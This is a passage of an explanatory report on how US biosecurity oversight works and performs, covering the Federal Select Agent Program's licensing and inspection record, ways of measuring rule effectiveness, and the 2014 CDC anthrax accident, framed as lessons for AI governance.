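# How well biosecurity oversight has worked, and what its record means for AI governance

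## Biosecurity oversight and how to judge it

Biosecurity oversight is the set of rules and checks that governments, research funders and companies use to keep dangerous biological material, and the knowledge of how to make it, from causing harm. It overlaps with biosafety, and people often confuse the two terms. Biosafety protects people and the environment from accidents with biological agents, such as a needle that slips or a sample that is still alive when it leaves the laboratory. Biosecurity protects biological agents and knowledge from theft and deliberate misuse. The current American definitions, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), divide the two mainly by intent. Biosafety covers unintentional exposure, contamination and release, while biosecurity covers unauthorised access, theft, misuse and intentional release, as well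 as loss, which need not be intentional.

Some measures serve both purposes. A sealed laboratory with controlled entry contains pathogens and also keeps out unauthorized people. But a background check on staff does not prevent accidents such as a torn glove.

### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories grade their containment by biosafety level (BSL), from BSL-1 to BSL-4. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, set out the levels in a joint manual. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, summarises them.

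At BSL-1, people work on open benches with organisms that do not consistently make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 is for agents of moderate hazard that cause human disease. The laboratory restricts entry during work, and staff use a biosafety cabinet or similar containment equipment for any step that could create splashes or a fine mist. BSL-3 laboratories have special engineering features because the agents in them may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents that can infect staff through the air, frequently kill, and have no vaccine or treatment. It also covers related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown.

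The institution chooses the biosafety level for each piece of work, in consultation with the scientist who leads the project, after assessing both the organism and the planned experiments. So the people who want to do the work are the first to judge how dangerous it is. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that the United States had no national standards for designing, building or operating high-containment laboratories. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), which compares the United States with other large economies, still describes a system in which federal agencies issue guidelines to research laboratories.

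### The tools, and what makes them binding

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes three ways to make an institution follow a rule. Congress can write the rule into law, with penalties for anyone who breaks it. A funding agency can make the rule a condition of a grant, so an institution that breaks it risks losing the money. Or institutions can govern themselves. The main oversight tools use all three, sometimes in combination.

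| Tool | What it covers | Who runs it | How it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP): registration, inspection, accident reports | Possession, use and transfer of select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a government list | CDC and the US Department of Agriculture | Law |
| Biosafety manual | Laboratory work with infectious or otherwise hazardous biological material | CDC and NIH publish it; institutions apply it | Voluntary, though some agencies make it a grant condition |
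| NIH Guidelines | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions that receive NIH money for such work | Institutional biosafety committees, under NIH rules | Funding condition |
| Review of dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes an agent more harmful in specified ways | Life-science research at institutions with federal funding | Institutions, funding agencies and a central review body | Funding condition |
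| Synthesis screening: checks on DNA orders and customers | Purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding | Suppliers screen; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests them | Funding condition, in full force from October 2027; voluntary for other sales |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development and possession of biological weapons by states | The member states | Treaty law |

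Only the first row carries general legal penalties inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2024 that no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable penalties beyond those in FSAP, which covers only certain agents and toxins. The health department's inspector general can investigate violations and fine both individuals and institutions. The service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) called FSAP a "partial exception" to the general absence of such a law. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* made the same point after the White House issued its new research policy in July 2026, so it still holds.

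The list had 68 agents and toxins in August 2024. A laboratory that handles none of them need not register, whatever its biosafety level.

Funding conditions can extend beyond the funded research. The NIH Guidelines can apply to a whole institution, including projects that NIH does not pay for. Under the July 2026 policy, an institution that takes federal life-science money must also look for dangerous gain-of-function work that it runs on private money, and report it every year. Institutions that take no federal money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to do the same. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping this research at all US entities would require further legislation.

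Many of the American rules in this uneven arrangement were responses to particular events, according to the Congressional Research Service. Synthesis screening is a good example. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace it to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations took the first steps against misuse, and in the mid-2000s they developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily. A series of reactions by government and industry followed, without any overall design.

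Several of these tools have since served as models for governing general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of tasks). This raises the question of whether a tool with a weak record in biology is a sound model for governing AI.

### Five measures of performance

Oversight can fail at different points, and a rule that does well at one may do badly at another. Five measures distinguish these points: coverage, compliance, detection of failures, consequences for violators, and harm prevented.

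Coverage is the share of the risky activity that a rule reaches. Measuring it requires the text of the rule, which is usually easy to get, and a count of both the covered and uncovered activity. For example, the policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 requires people and organisations with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, but it does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals (Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Nuclear Threat Initiative). Calculating the percentage covered would also require knowing how many orders each group places.

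The meaning of a coverage figure also depends on what is counted. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 target for more than 80% of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers. The share of orders screened could be quite different, since some suppliers ship far more than others. Partial coverage also works differently for accidents and misuse. If accidents are equally common in covered and uncovered work, a rule that reaches 80% of the work reaches about 80% of the accidents, but a person who intends harm will look for the remaining 20%. That is presumably why the targets also include enough secrecy to stop a bad actor from working out which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy is sensible, but it limits what outsiders can find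 out about coverage.

Coverage is easier to establish when a rule uses a list, because an organism is either on it or not. The July 2026 research policy moves away from lists towards judging risk by whether people with relevant expertise would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". This test can catch hazards that no list anticipated, but two institutions may disagree about which research it covers.

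Compliance is whether the people a rule covers do what it requires. Their own assurances are weak evidence of it. Inspections and audits are better, particularly when cases are chosen at random, because the results can then be used to estimate compliance in the cases nobody checked. Under the July 2026 policy, a lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal involves dangerous gain-of-function research, and the central review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Auditing 25% would be a generous sample, but the policy sets no minimum.

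Audits of paperwork can also fail to show whether a rule is achieving its purpose. David Gillum, who has worked in biosafety for more than thirty years, wrote in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, autumn 2025) that some researchers had begun to word grant proposals vaguely to avoid review. This is a practitioner's report, and he gives no numbers. If he is right, auditors could find every form correct while a good deal of research went unreviewed.

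Detection of failures is whether anyone notices when something goes wrong, and how quickly. Accident logs omit accidents that nobody discovered, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, sometimes by chance. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion article *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* points to unlicensed biological laboratories that operated until somebody came across them by accident. Such cases suggest that detection is weak, but they do not show how many similar laboratories remain.

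Red-teaming is much more informative because evaluators pose as attackers, so they know the right answer in advance and can calculate how often the system misses. Monrad and colleagues propose that 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and they set this target separately from coverage. The separate target is useful because a company could screen every order and still fail to recognise a dangerous one. Under the November 2026 policy, NIST is to run tests of this kind on both screening systems and suppliers.

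Accidents inside laboratories are harder to stage as tests. Gillum's essay calls instead for a national system of anonymous reports, including reports of close calls, modeled on those in aviation and other hazardous industries. People may well report more when they have nothing to fear, but an authority cannot easily punish a violator whose name it does not know.

Judging the consequences for violators requires a list of confirmed violations, with the action that followed each, how long it took, and whether the violator changed its conduct. The maximum penalty in a rulebook is poor evidence of what violators actually face. Both of the 2026 policies allow the government to cut off funding at once and to bar an institution from federal life-science money for up to five years, which would be severe for a research university, but only actual cases can show whether an agency would do that to a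 large one. A short list of penalties is also ambiguous, because it could reflect few violations, poor detection, or officials who prefer to negotiate.

Harm prevented, which is the purpose of the other four, is the difference between the infections, deaths and thefts that would have occurred without the rule and those that did occur. Two gaps in the evidence make this difference hard to measure.

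### The missing counterfactual and the missing denominator

Nobody can observe the accidents that a rule prevented, so estimating them requires a counterfactual, meaning an account of what would have happened without the rule. The usual ways of building one work badly for biosecurity.

Comparing the years before and after a rule can mislead, because rules in this field tend to follow alarming events. An unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the government does, so a rule introduced just after a cluster of accidents will often seem to have worked. Comparing regulated laboratories with unregulated ones is no easier, because the two groups handle different organisms and laboratories outside FSAP do not send it accident reports for comparison.

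The worst outcomes have happened too rarely to compare. Suppose a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over thirty years, that chance stays above 5% for any *p* below about 0.095, so thirty years without a disaster cannot rule out an annual risk of up to about 9.5% at the customary 95% level of confidence. A rule that cut the annual risk from 8% to 2% would be a great success, but the chance of thirty years without a disaster would be about 8% without the rule and 55% with it. Such a record favours the view that the rule worked, but not by enough to settle the matter.

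The other gap is the denominator. Authorities count accidents, but usually nobody counts the risky procedures in which an accident could have happened. The number of reports in a year is the product of three quantities:

reports = procedures × failures per procedure × share of failures that someone notices and reports

Only the number on the left appears in an annual table. If reports double from 100 to 200, laboratories may have done twice as much work at the same level of risk, their work may have become twice as dangerous, or staff may have become twice as likely to report incidents, which would be good news.

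Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. In 2022, FSAP had 234 registered entities and 8,516 registered individuals; 187 of the entities had BSL-3 laboratories and 8 had BSL-4 laboratories. An entity is a legal body, such as a university or company, and may have several facilities with several laboratories in each. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national total of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories may also be higher than the registered number, because laboratories without select agents need not register. None of these figures measures the amount of work, which can vary widely, since one laboratory may open infected cultures every day and another twice a year.

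It is not clear in advance which procedures to count. In Gillum's example, a routine genetic experiment on a common gut bacterium sometimes produces a form with features linked to greater virulence. Nobody would have registered the experiment as risky when it began.

Rates per laboratory or per registered person can stand in for the true rate if the amount and type of work stay roughly constant. Synthesis screening is easier to measure than laboratory work, because a supplier knows how many orders it received and a tester knows how many of them were dangerous. The resulting miss rate measures how well the screening works. Estimating how many attacks it prevented would also require knowing how many people tried, or would have tried, to place a dangerous order.

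## Licensing and inspection of laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) is the closest thing American biology has to a licensing system. A laboratory needs a certificate before it may hold a select agent, it must tell the government who will work with the agent and in which rooms, and inspectors may enter without notice. The program is an obvious precedent for licensing AI developers, and *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines it for lessons on AI regulation.

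### Growth by reaction

Congress built the programme in stages, and the main ones followed security incidents. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit of the programme, traces the first stage to a person in the United States who unlawfully obtained the plague bacterium by mail order. In 1996 Congress told the health department to list the most threatening agents and control their transfer. The department gave the job to CDC, which required laboratories to register if they sent or received a listed agent, but not if they only kept one.

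Researchers had input into this first rule. According to *Pathogen Security*, an article on whether such rules help or hinder science, the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members to comment on the draft, and CDC adopted many of the suggestions it received. Congress had also required the rule to keep agents available for legitimate research and teaching.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn led to much stricter laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and a bioterrorism act of 2002 restricted who could access select agents. The 2002 act also extended the programme from transfers to possession and use, and gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers over agents that threaten animals and plants.

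The FBI later attributed the anthrax letters to an insider at an Army laboratory. If the FBI was right, the safeguards of 2001 and 2002 would probably not have stopped the sender, because registration and background checks keep out strangers and people with disqualifying records but not employees in good standing.

Rules aimed more directly at insiders came about eleven years after the letters. A 2010 executive order told the two departments to identify the agents most open to deliberate misuse, and they published final rules in October 2012. In March 2017, 13 of the 66 listed agents were in this group, called Tier 1. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must assess each person's suitability before granting access, install extra barriers and intrusion detection, and limit entry outside business hours. It must also brief staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

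### One laboratory's path through the system

A university laboratory that wants to study the plague bacterium, a Tier 1 agent, submits an application describing the building and rooms, the agents, the planned work, and everyone who will have access. The application goes to CDC because the bacterium is on the health department's part of the list. The Department of Agriculture handles agents that threaten only animals or plants. For agents that threaten both people and animals, the laboratory may apply to either agency.

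The university appoints a responsible official, who must make sure the laboratory complies. For each person who needs access, this official obtains an identifying number and sends the FBI a form and two fingerprint cards, as *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes. The FBI then searches electronic records for facts that legally disqualify the person. Clearance lasts three years.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held a clearance, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report. The programme denied access to 18 people that year:

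| Reason for denial, 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Under indictment for such a crime | 1 |
| Formal legal finding about mental condition | 1 |

Four of the 18 applicants who were denied appealed, and all four lost. The programme granted 4,210 approvals in the same year, so it turned away roughly four applicants in every thousand. The check may deter more people than it rejects, since people who expect to fail may never apply. But none of the denials was based on a suspected link to terrorism, and a records search cannot reveal what a person with a clean record intends.

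Before it can start work, the university also needs a security plan, a biosafety plan and an incident response plan. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* lists what these involve. The security plan is based on a site-specific risk assessment, and the incident response plan must fit local emergency services' arrangements. Staff must complete training and take part in drills, and the laboratory must keep its inventory, access and transfer records for three years.

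Inspectors then visit to compare the application with the building. If the laboratory passes, it receives a certificate for the work it described. Approval can take years. The programme reviewed 15 new applications in 2024, of which 12 dated from earlier years. It approved seven, including one submitted in 2019. Applicants may cause some of the delay, because they cannot pass an inspection until their laboratories are ready.

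A laboratory must request an amendment to its certificate before it adds a room, an agent or a line of work. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments that needed its review, and 551 of them changed the description of existing work.

Certificates last for up to three years. Before renewing one, inspectors review all the registered rooms and documents. Between renewals they make at least one verification inspection, concentrating on where non-compliance is most likely. In February 2017 the programme decided to make all verification inspections unannounced. It also aims to inspect BSL-4 laboratories every year. One or two inspectors may be able to inspect a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one can take ten inspectors a couple of weeks.

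At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered entities, and it carried out 196 inspections that year. Of these, 141 were primarily verification inspections, 24 were for renewals, 15 for amendments, 9 for maximum containment, 5 for new applicants and 2 for compliance problems. Renewals spread evenly over three years would come to about 77 a year, so renewal dates presumably cluster in certain years. In 2017 the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported that CDC had met its goal for renewal inspections at nearly all entities between 2013 and 2015.

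After an inspection, the laboratory receives a written report. The Federal Select Agent Program says it issued 164 final reports in 2025, taking 19 business days on average and meeting its target of 30 business days for 88% of them. Both its parent departments had a lapse in funding that year, according to its announcement of the figures (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). If a report describes a systemic failure, the laboratory has 30 days to correct it or may agree to a longer corrective plan, under the programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. A laboratory that does neither risks suspension.

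### What inspectors find

Inspectors recorded 3,447 departures from the regulations between 2019 and 2023, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*. Biosafety departures were by far the most common.

| Subject of the rule | Departures, 2019–2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 1,511 | 44% |
| Security | 453 | 13% |
| Records | 443 | 13% |
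| Training | 407 | 12% |
| Incident response | 355 | 10% |
| Duties of the responsible official | 121 | 4% |
| Registration, personnel checks, and reports of theft, loss or release | 157 | 5% |

The average number of departures per inspection fell from 4.2 in 2019 to 3.1 in 2023. Compliance may have improved, or inspectors may have been less thorough or visited different kinds of laboratory. Some inspections had much worse results than average, with 23 departures in the worst inspection of 2022 and 17 in the worst of 2023.

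These figures seem slightly inconsistent with the programme's annual report for 2024, which concludes that most registered entities comply and cites the small number of compliance issues it identified. That report counts corrective plans, suspensions and referrals to investigators, but not ordinary departures from the rules, of which inspectors had found about three per visit the year before. The figures and the report's conclusion can both be true if most departures are minor, so the severity of the findings is more informative than their number.

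Bjork and Sosin (2017), in *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections*, examined the severity of findings from 296 inspections that CDC led in 2014 and 2015. They sorted the findings into biosafety, security and other matters, and gave each one a risk level and a score for perceived severity. They analysed 1,153 biosafety findings and 1,114 security findings.

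Equipment and facilities were the largest group of biosafety findings (28%), and access restrictions accounted for 33% of the security findings. Among higher-risk findings, though, the largest groups were containment failures for biosafety and inventory discrepancies for security.

Commercial entities had the highest median risk score per inspection, at 17. Private non-profit bodies scored 13, academic and federal entities 10 each, and state and local government entities 8. The scores are cumulative, so a large site with many rooms can score badly even if each room is fairly well run.

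The comparison of announced and unannounced visits is the most useful result for designing an inspection system. On unannounced visits, 21% of biosafety findings fell into the upper risk levels, against 12% on announced ones. For security findings, the shares were 18% and 7%. The simplest explanation is that laboratories fix serious problems when they know inspectors are coming. However, inspectors may have reserved unannounced visits for laboratories they already had doubts about, which would produce the same difference. The visits were not assigned at random, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. Bjork and Sosin conclude, with suitable caution, that more unannounced inspections "may be beneficial".

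BSL-4 inspections had a median biosafety score of 13 and a median security score of 0, compared with 5 and 4 for other inspections. The security score of 0 is weak evidence that these laboratories are secure, because maximum-containment inspections concentrate on containment. In 2008 GAO found that CDC had approved two BSL-4 laboratories with fewer perimeter security controls than the other three GAO assessed. GAO attributed the better security at those three to additional rules imposed by the federal agencies that owned or controlled them, not to the select agent regulations. The Tier 1 standards came later and may have narrowed the gap.

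Laboratories must also inspect themselves every year. When HHS OIG asked 21 entities about their inspections from 2013 to 2015, 18 said they had done so in every area where they used or stored select agents. Since the entities were reporting on themselves, the true number is probably no higher than 18.

### The limits of a fixed list

FSAP's list consists mostly of named species, viruses and toxins, so it cannot easily include an organism that nobody has made yet. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wrote that the programme "necessarily focuses on the known" and described its purpose as removing the easiest options for somebody who wants a biological weapon. The list works best for known stocks that move between registered laboratories, because each culture keeps its name and legal status when it moves.

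Synthetic DNA makes it harder to define what the programme should regulate. The list already covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and synthetic genes for the toxic forms of listed toxins. But *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal analysis, identifies the programme's focus on whole genomes as a key limitation because it leaves out shorter sequences of concern. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, argues more broadly that American biosecurity authorities recognise only the dangers their existing tools can address, which it calls the streetlight effect. Williams, Popescu and Berke (2025) surveyed gaps in the programme in a RAND report, *Identifying and Closing Gaps in the Federal Select Agent Program*, and suggested ways to mitigate them as biotechnology advances.

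A good reply to this criticism is that a list tells people in advance whether the rules apply to them. They need to know this because breaking the rules can bring fines or even criminal investigation.

The list can also change, and it already includes some engineered agents, such as hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. Laboratories need separate approval for certain experiments on listed agents, such as transferring drug resistance to an agent that does not acquire it naturally. In 2024 the programme received two requests to conduct such restricted experiments, both to produce recombinant botulinum neurotoxin, and approved both.

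This reply is only partly right. The departments must review the list every two years, but the latest revision, proposed in January 2024, did not take effect until January 2025. Somebody also has to foresee a danger before the departments can list it. And the list can cover too much, because a species name includes weakened strains unless the programme excludes them. The programme received one new exclusion request in 2024, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and denied it.

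Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act names many organisms in schedules, but its licensing system also covers unnamed pathogens that belong to a regulated risk group. A newly discovered or modified organism can therefore be covered before anyone amends a schedule. GAO found that Canada and Great Britain both regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens and laboratory activities, and that their regulators concentrate on biosafety because accidents had prompted their laws. American inspectors have concentrated on security because their programme began after a mail-order purchase of a pathogen and grew after terrorist attacks.

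The Canadian approach clearly has better coverage. GAO's comparison does not show whether it prevents more harm, because GAO set out to identify different approaches, not to measure accident rates. Broader coverage also costs money. CDC and the Department of Agriculture spent about $26.5 million on FSAP in the 2016 fiscal year, or roughly $96,000 for each of the 276 laboratories registered that December. Few governments would inspect every laboratory with a hazardous microbe that intensively, so a broad licence presumably needs lighter checks for lower-risk laboratories.

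A risk test also moves some of the judgement from officials to laboratories. Two scientists may disagree about the risk group of a modified organism, much as institutions may disagree about what the July 2026 research policy covers.

### Checklists and the highest risks

FSAP inspectors work through checklists based on the select agent regulations, the biosafety manual and the NIH Guidelines. For its 2017 review, GAO brought together 18 experts and interviewed representatives of 18 registered laboratories. Many in both groups worried about the hours inspectors spent counting vials and reading inventory records, which left less time for other aspects of safety and security. The experts said these checks did little to reduce the risk of theft. Some laboratories complained of time-consuming record reviews to confirm that a nickname such as "Rob" matched a registered "Robert".

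Some of the experts made the more serious complaint that the programme had put too little emphasis on verifying that laboratory procedures were safe and effective, and that this may have contributed to the accidental releases of 2014 and 2015. The programme replied that laboratories are responsible for validating their own procedures, although revised regulations in January 2017 added requirements on validating inactivation.

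Officials from the Department of Agriculture defended the emphasis on security. They said that Congress had created the programme for that purpose, and that inspectors can check a lock much more easily than they can judge whether people carry out a procedure safely. They also wanted laboratories to be free to choose the biosafety practices that suited their facilities, which is reasonable because laboratories differ a great deal. But ease of inspection was a poor reason to emphasise security when the recent serious incidents had involved biosafety and no laboratory had reported a theft since reporting began in 2003. Officials could answer that the security measures prevented thefts, but nobody knows how many thefts would have occurred without them.

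The inspection data weaken the criticism somewhat. In Bjork and Sosin's sample, biosafety findings slightly outnumbered security findings, and between 2019 and 2023 there were more than three times as many departures for biosafety as for security. Most laboratory representatives GAO interviewed said inspectors had the knowledge they needed and wrote generally fair and accurate reports. But these laboratories were not a representative sample. Inspectors could also find many biosafety departures while checking certificates and signs more often than they watch people work.

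An internal review by the CDC (2015) found that select agent laboratories had no standard way of assessing which of their activities were most dangerous, and called for clear grades of severity for inspection findings. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) now grades each departure from its requirements as low, moderate or serious. It also commissioned a study of risk assessment from Sandia National Laboratories. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* draws on interviews with FSAP staff and registered entities, and reviews how regulators oversee the nuclear industry, aviation and offshore drilling.

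GAO recommended in 2017 that the programme identify the laboratory activities with the highest risks and direct inspections towards them. By September 2020 the programme was scheduling inspections with two scores for each entity, rather than for each activity. One score reflects the entity's size, agents and other registration details, and the other reflects its past compliance problems. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The scores can direct inspectors to a riskier university, which is an improvement on treating all laboratories alike. However, they do not show which procedures to examine there, and the experts' main complaint had been about procedures.

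### Regulators with laboratories of their own

CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run FSAP, and both own laboratories that it regulates. FSAP therefore did not meet GAO's standard for independence, which requires an overseer to be structurally separate from the bodies it oversees. One of GAO's experts said that agencies cannot regulate themselves.

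The two agencies had tried to solve the problem by inspecting each other. In 2012 they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. In March 2015 they added that CDC would lead inspections of all Department of Agriculture laboratories. Yet APHIS led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later that year, including one at a laboratory it owned. APHIS officials told GAO they had overlooked the new rule.

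Programme officials see advantages in the present structure. Inspectors can ask CDC and APHIS scientists about unfamiliar techniques or equipment, whereas an independent agency would need another source of advice. Officials said that CDC's emergency preparedness office, which runs CDC's half of the programme, also helped them respond quickly when it emerged in 2015 that a Defense Department laboratory had shipped live anthrax bacteria. The inspectors and the laboratories they visit mostly answer to different managers. The one exception is a complex of APHIS laboratories in the same division as APHIS's inspectors. It registered with CDC, which leads its inspections.

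The programme has since tightened its arrangements. Since December 2017, CDC and APHIS have checked who will lead each inspection before confirming it. In 2019 an outside reviewer made eight recommendations on independence, and a senior official told GAO that an independent board would regularly assess the risks. GAO now lists all 11 of its 2017 recommendations as implemented.

That record is better than many government audits achieve, but the new rule is narrower than the one APHIS had overlooked. The new rule requires CDC to lead inspections only of laboratories that APHIS owns, whereas the old one covered every laboratory in the Department of Agriculture. APHIS may now inspect a laboratory owned by another agency in the department, where one of the three inspections that GAO criticised took place.

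It is hard to tell whether this structure has made inspectors lenient. In Bjork and Sosin's study, federal entities had the same median risk score as universities and a higher score than state and local bodies, which does not suggest favouritism. But the study covered only inspections that CDC led, and the federal group included laboratories unconnected to either regulator. A better test would compare scores at CDC and APHIS laboratories with those at similar laboratories elsewhere.

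In Great Britain, an independent health and safety agency licenses and inspects laboratories. Several American proposals would do something similar and bring the scattered rules together. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, describes federal policy as fragmented, with major gaps in some areas and excessive requirements in others, and calls for a fully independent system. The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a single agency for biosafety and biosecurity.

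### The burden on research

In the 2010 executive order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the government noted concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". It blamed variation and poor coordination among the agencies that oversee and inspect laboratories. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, a 2012 paper on maximum-containment laboratories, describes how agencies that work with select agents had added stricter safety, security and accountability programmes of their own. A laboratory director may therefore blame FSAP for requirements that another agency imposed.

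The programme's own figures show a marked decline in some kinds of activity:

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered entities | 291 (2015) | 230 |
| Approved transfers of select agents | 463 (2015) | 231 |
| People with clearance | 8,516 (2022) | 8,902 |

The number of entities fell by 21% and approved transfers halved. The burden of compliance may have driven laboratories away, but the declines could also have occurred because research money moved to other subjects, laboratories merged their work into fewer sites, or changes to the list released some laboratories from the rules. The three entities that withdrew in 2024 all said that they no longer needed select agents, though the paperwork could have made the projects that required those agents unattractive. The number of people with clearance, however, rose between 2022 and 2024.

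The complaints about vial counts and nicknames are first-hand and specific, and they are fairly strong evidence that FSAP imposes some unnecessary work. They are much weaker evidence that it has substantially reduced valuable research, because they do not show how much research the rules prevented. To measure that, researchers would need to compare spending and output on listed agents with those on similar unlisted ones, before and after the rules changed.

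## The federal laboratory accidents of 2014 and 2015

Between June 2014 and May 2015, five serious mistakes came to light at US government laboratories. Three happened at CDC in Atlanta, one on the NIH campus outside Washington, and one at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. CDC runs half of FSAP, so one would expect its scientists to know the select agent rules well.

Official investigators reconstructed most of these cases in detail. Unlike inspection statistics, their findings show which safeguard failed and how the mistake was discovered.

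### Anthrax samples at CDC, June 2014

The first accident began in a CDC laboratory that helps the country prepare for bioterrorism and supports a network of about 150 laboratories that can test for biological threats. In June 2014 its staff wanted to see whether machines that identify bacteria by their proteins could detect anthrax faster than the usual methods. The machines were in BSL-2 laboratories, so the staff first had to kill the bacteria in their BSL-3 laboratory. Most of what follows comes from the internal review that CDC (2014) published on 11 July.

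On 2 June the laboratory's supervisor asked for advice from a colleague who had used the machine with *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that infect livestock and people. The colleague's team had found that its chemical treatment killed three species of *Brucella*. But anthrax bacteria, unlike *Brucella*, form spores, a dormant state that is much harder to kill. Nobody at the anthrax laboratory checked whether the treatment worked on spores. At least two research teams had already published methods for using anthrax in this kind of machine. Both filtered their samples to remove spores, and one had concluded that a similar treatment did not sterilise anthrax.

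On 5 June a fairly new member of the laboratory treated samples of eight select agents, including anthrax. The supervisor had asked for virulent strains in case harmless ones gave a different reading, although the machine identifies only the species. After ten minutes of treatment, the scientist and a colleague spread some of each sample on plates of growth medium to see whether anything was still alive. The anthrax laboratory waited 24 hours before reading the plates, instead of the 48 hours the *Brucella* team waited, because the scientist had understood a telephone conversation differently. Nothing had grown, so the scientist moved the samples into a BSL-2 room and, over the following week, took portions to two other BSL-2 laboratories.

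CDC discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had meant to sterilise the plates after 24 hours and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June the second scientist took them out for disposal and saw anthrax growing on one. CDC acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the accident if the scientist had sterilised the plates as planned.

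Waiting the full 48 hours might not have revealed the surviving bacteria, because the treatment had damaged them and traces of the chemicals on the plate could have slowed their growth. CDC could say only that the growth appeared between the second and the eighth day.

The staff reported the growth immediately, but the wider response was slow, and nobody was in overall charge of it for the first week. Investigators had to use interviews, door records and security video to work out who had been near the samples, and the door records were incomplete because staff sometimes followed a colleague in without swiping their own cards. Some scientists who worked nearby first learned of the accident when they saw CDC closing laboratories. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture found that some workers had waited five days for a medical examination and that the laboratories had used expired disinfectant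 (Stobbe, 2014, *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems*). They also found keys left in refrigerators that held anthrax (Begley and Morgan, 2014, *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*).

### How many people the anthrax accident affected

Officials and the press gave several figures for the number of staff involved. The figures differ mainly because they count different groups.

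| Date in 2014 | Staff | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | 2 | Went to an emergency department for assessment |
| 19 June | 7 | May have had direct contact with live samples |
| 19 June | About 75 | Were under monitoring and receiving antibiotics |
| By 30 June | 81 | Had received advice to take antibiotics |
| 30 June | About half of the 81 | Still had some possibility of exposure |
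| 10 July | 0 | Had fallen ill |

The figures for 19 June appear in *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*, an article from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. CDC's director, Frieden, gave Congress the figure of 81 in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*. He explained that CDC had "taken no chances" at first and later told about half of the group to stop the antibiotics, leaving roughly 40 people for whom it could not rule out a small increase in risk. Reports of "more than 80" exposed workers therefore describe people treated as a precaution, not people known to have inhaled anthrax.

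Anthrax can appear as late as 60 days after exposure, so in July it was too early to be sure that no one had been infected. But no cases emerged afterwards, and laboratory evidence also suggests the risk was small. CDC and an outside laboratory in Michigan repeated the treatment on actively growing anthrax bacteria, and it killed them all. CDC also tried it on 50,000 spores, and four were still alive after 24 hours. The samples that left the BSL-3 laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, while the plate that grew anthrax came from material treated for ten minutes. Swabs of surfaces in the affected laboratories found no live anthrax.

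### A rule that covered only the previous accident

The same laboratory had made a very similar mistake in 2006, when it sent anthrax DNA to two outside laboratories and one of them found live bacteria in it. Afterwards the laboratory introduced quality checks and required its lead scientist to sign for any DNA from a bacterial select agent before it left.

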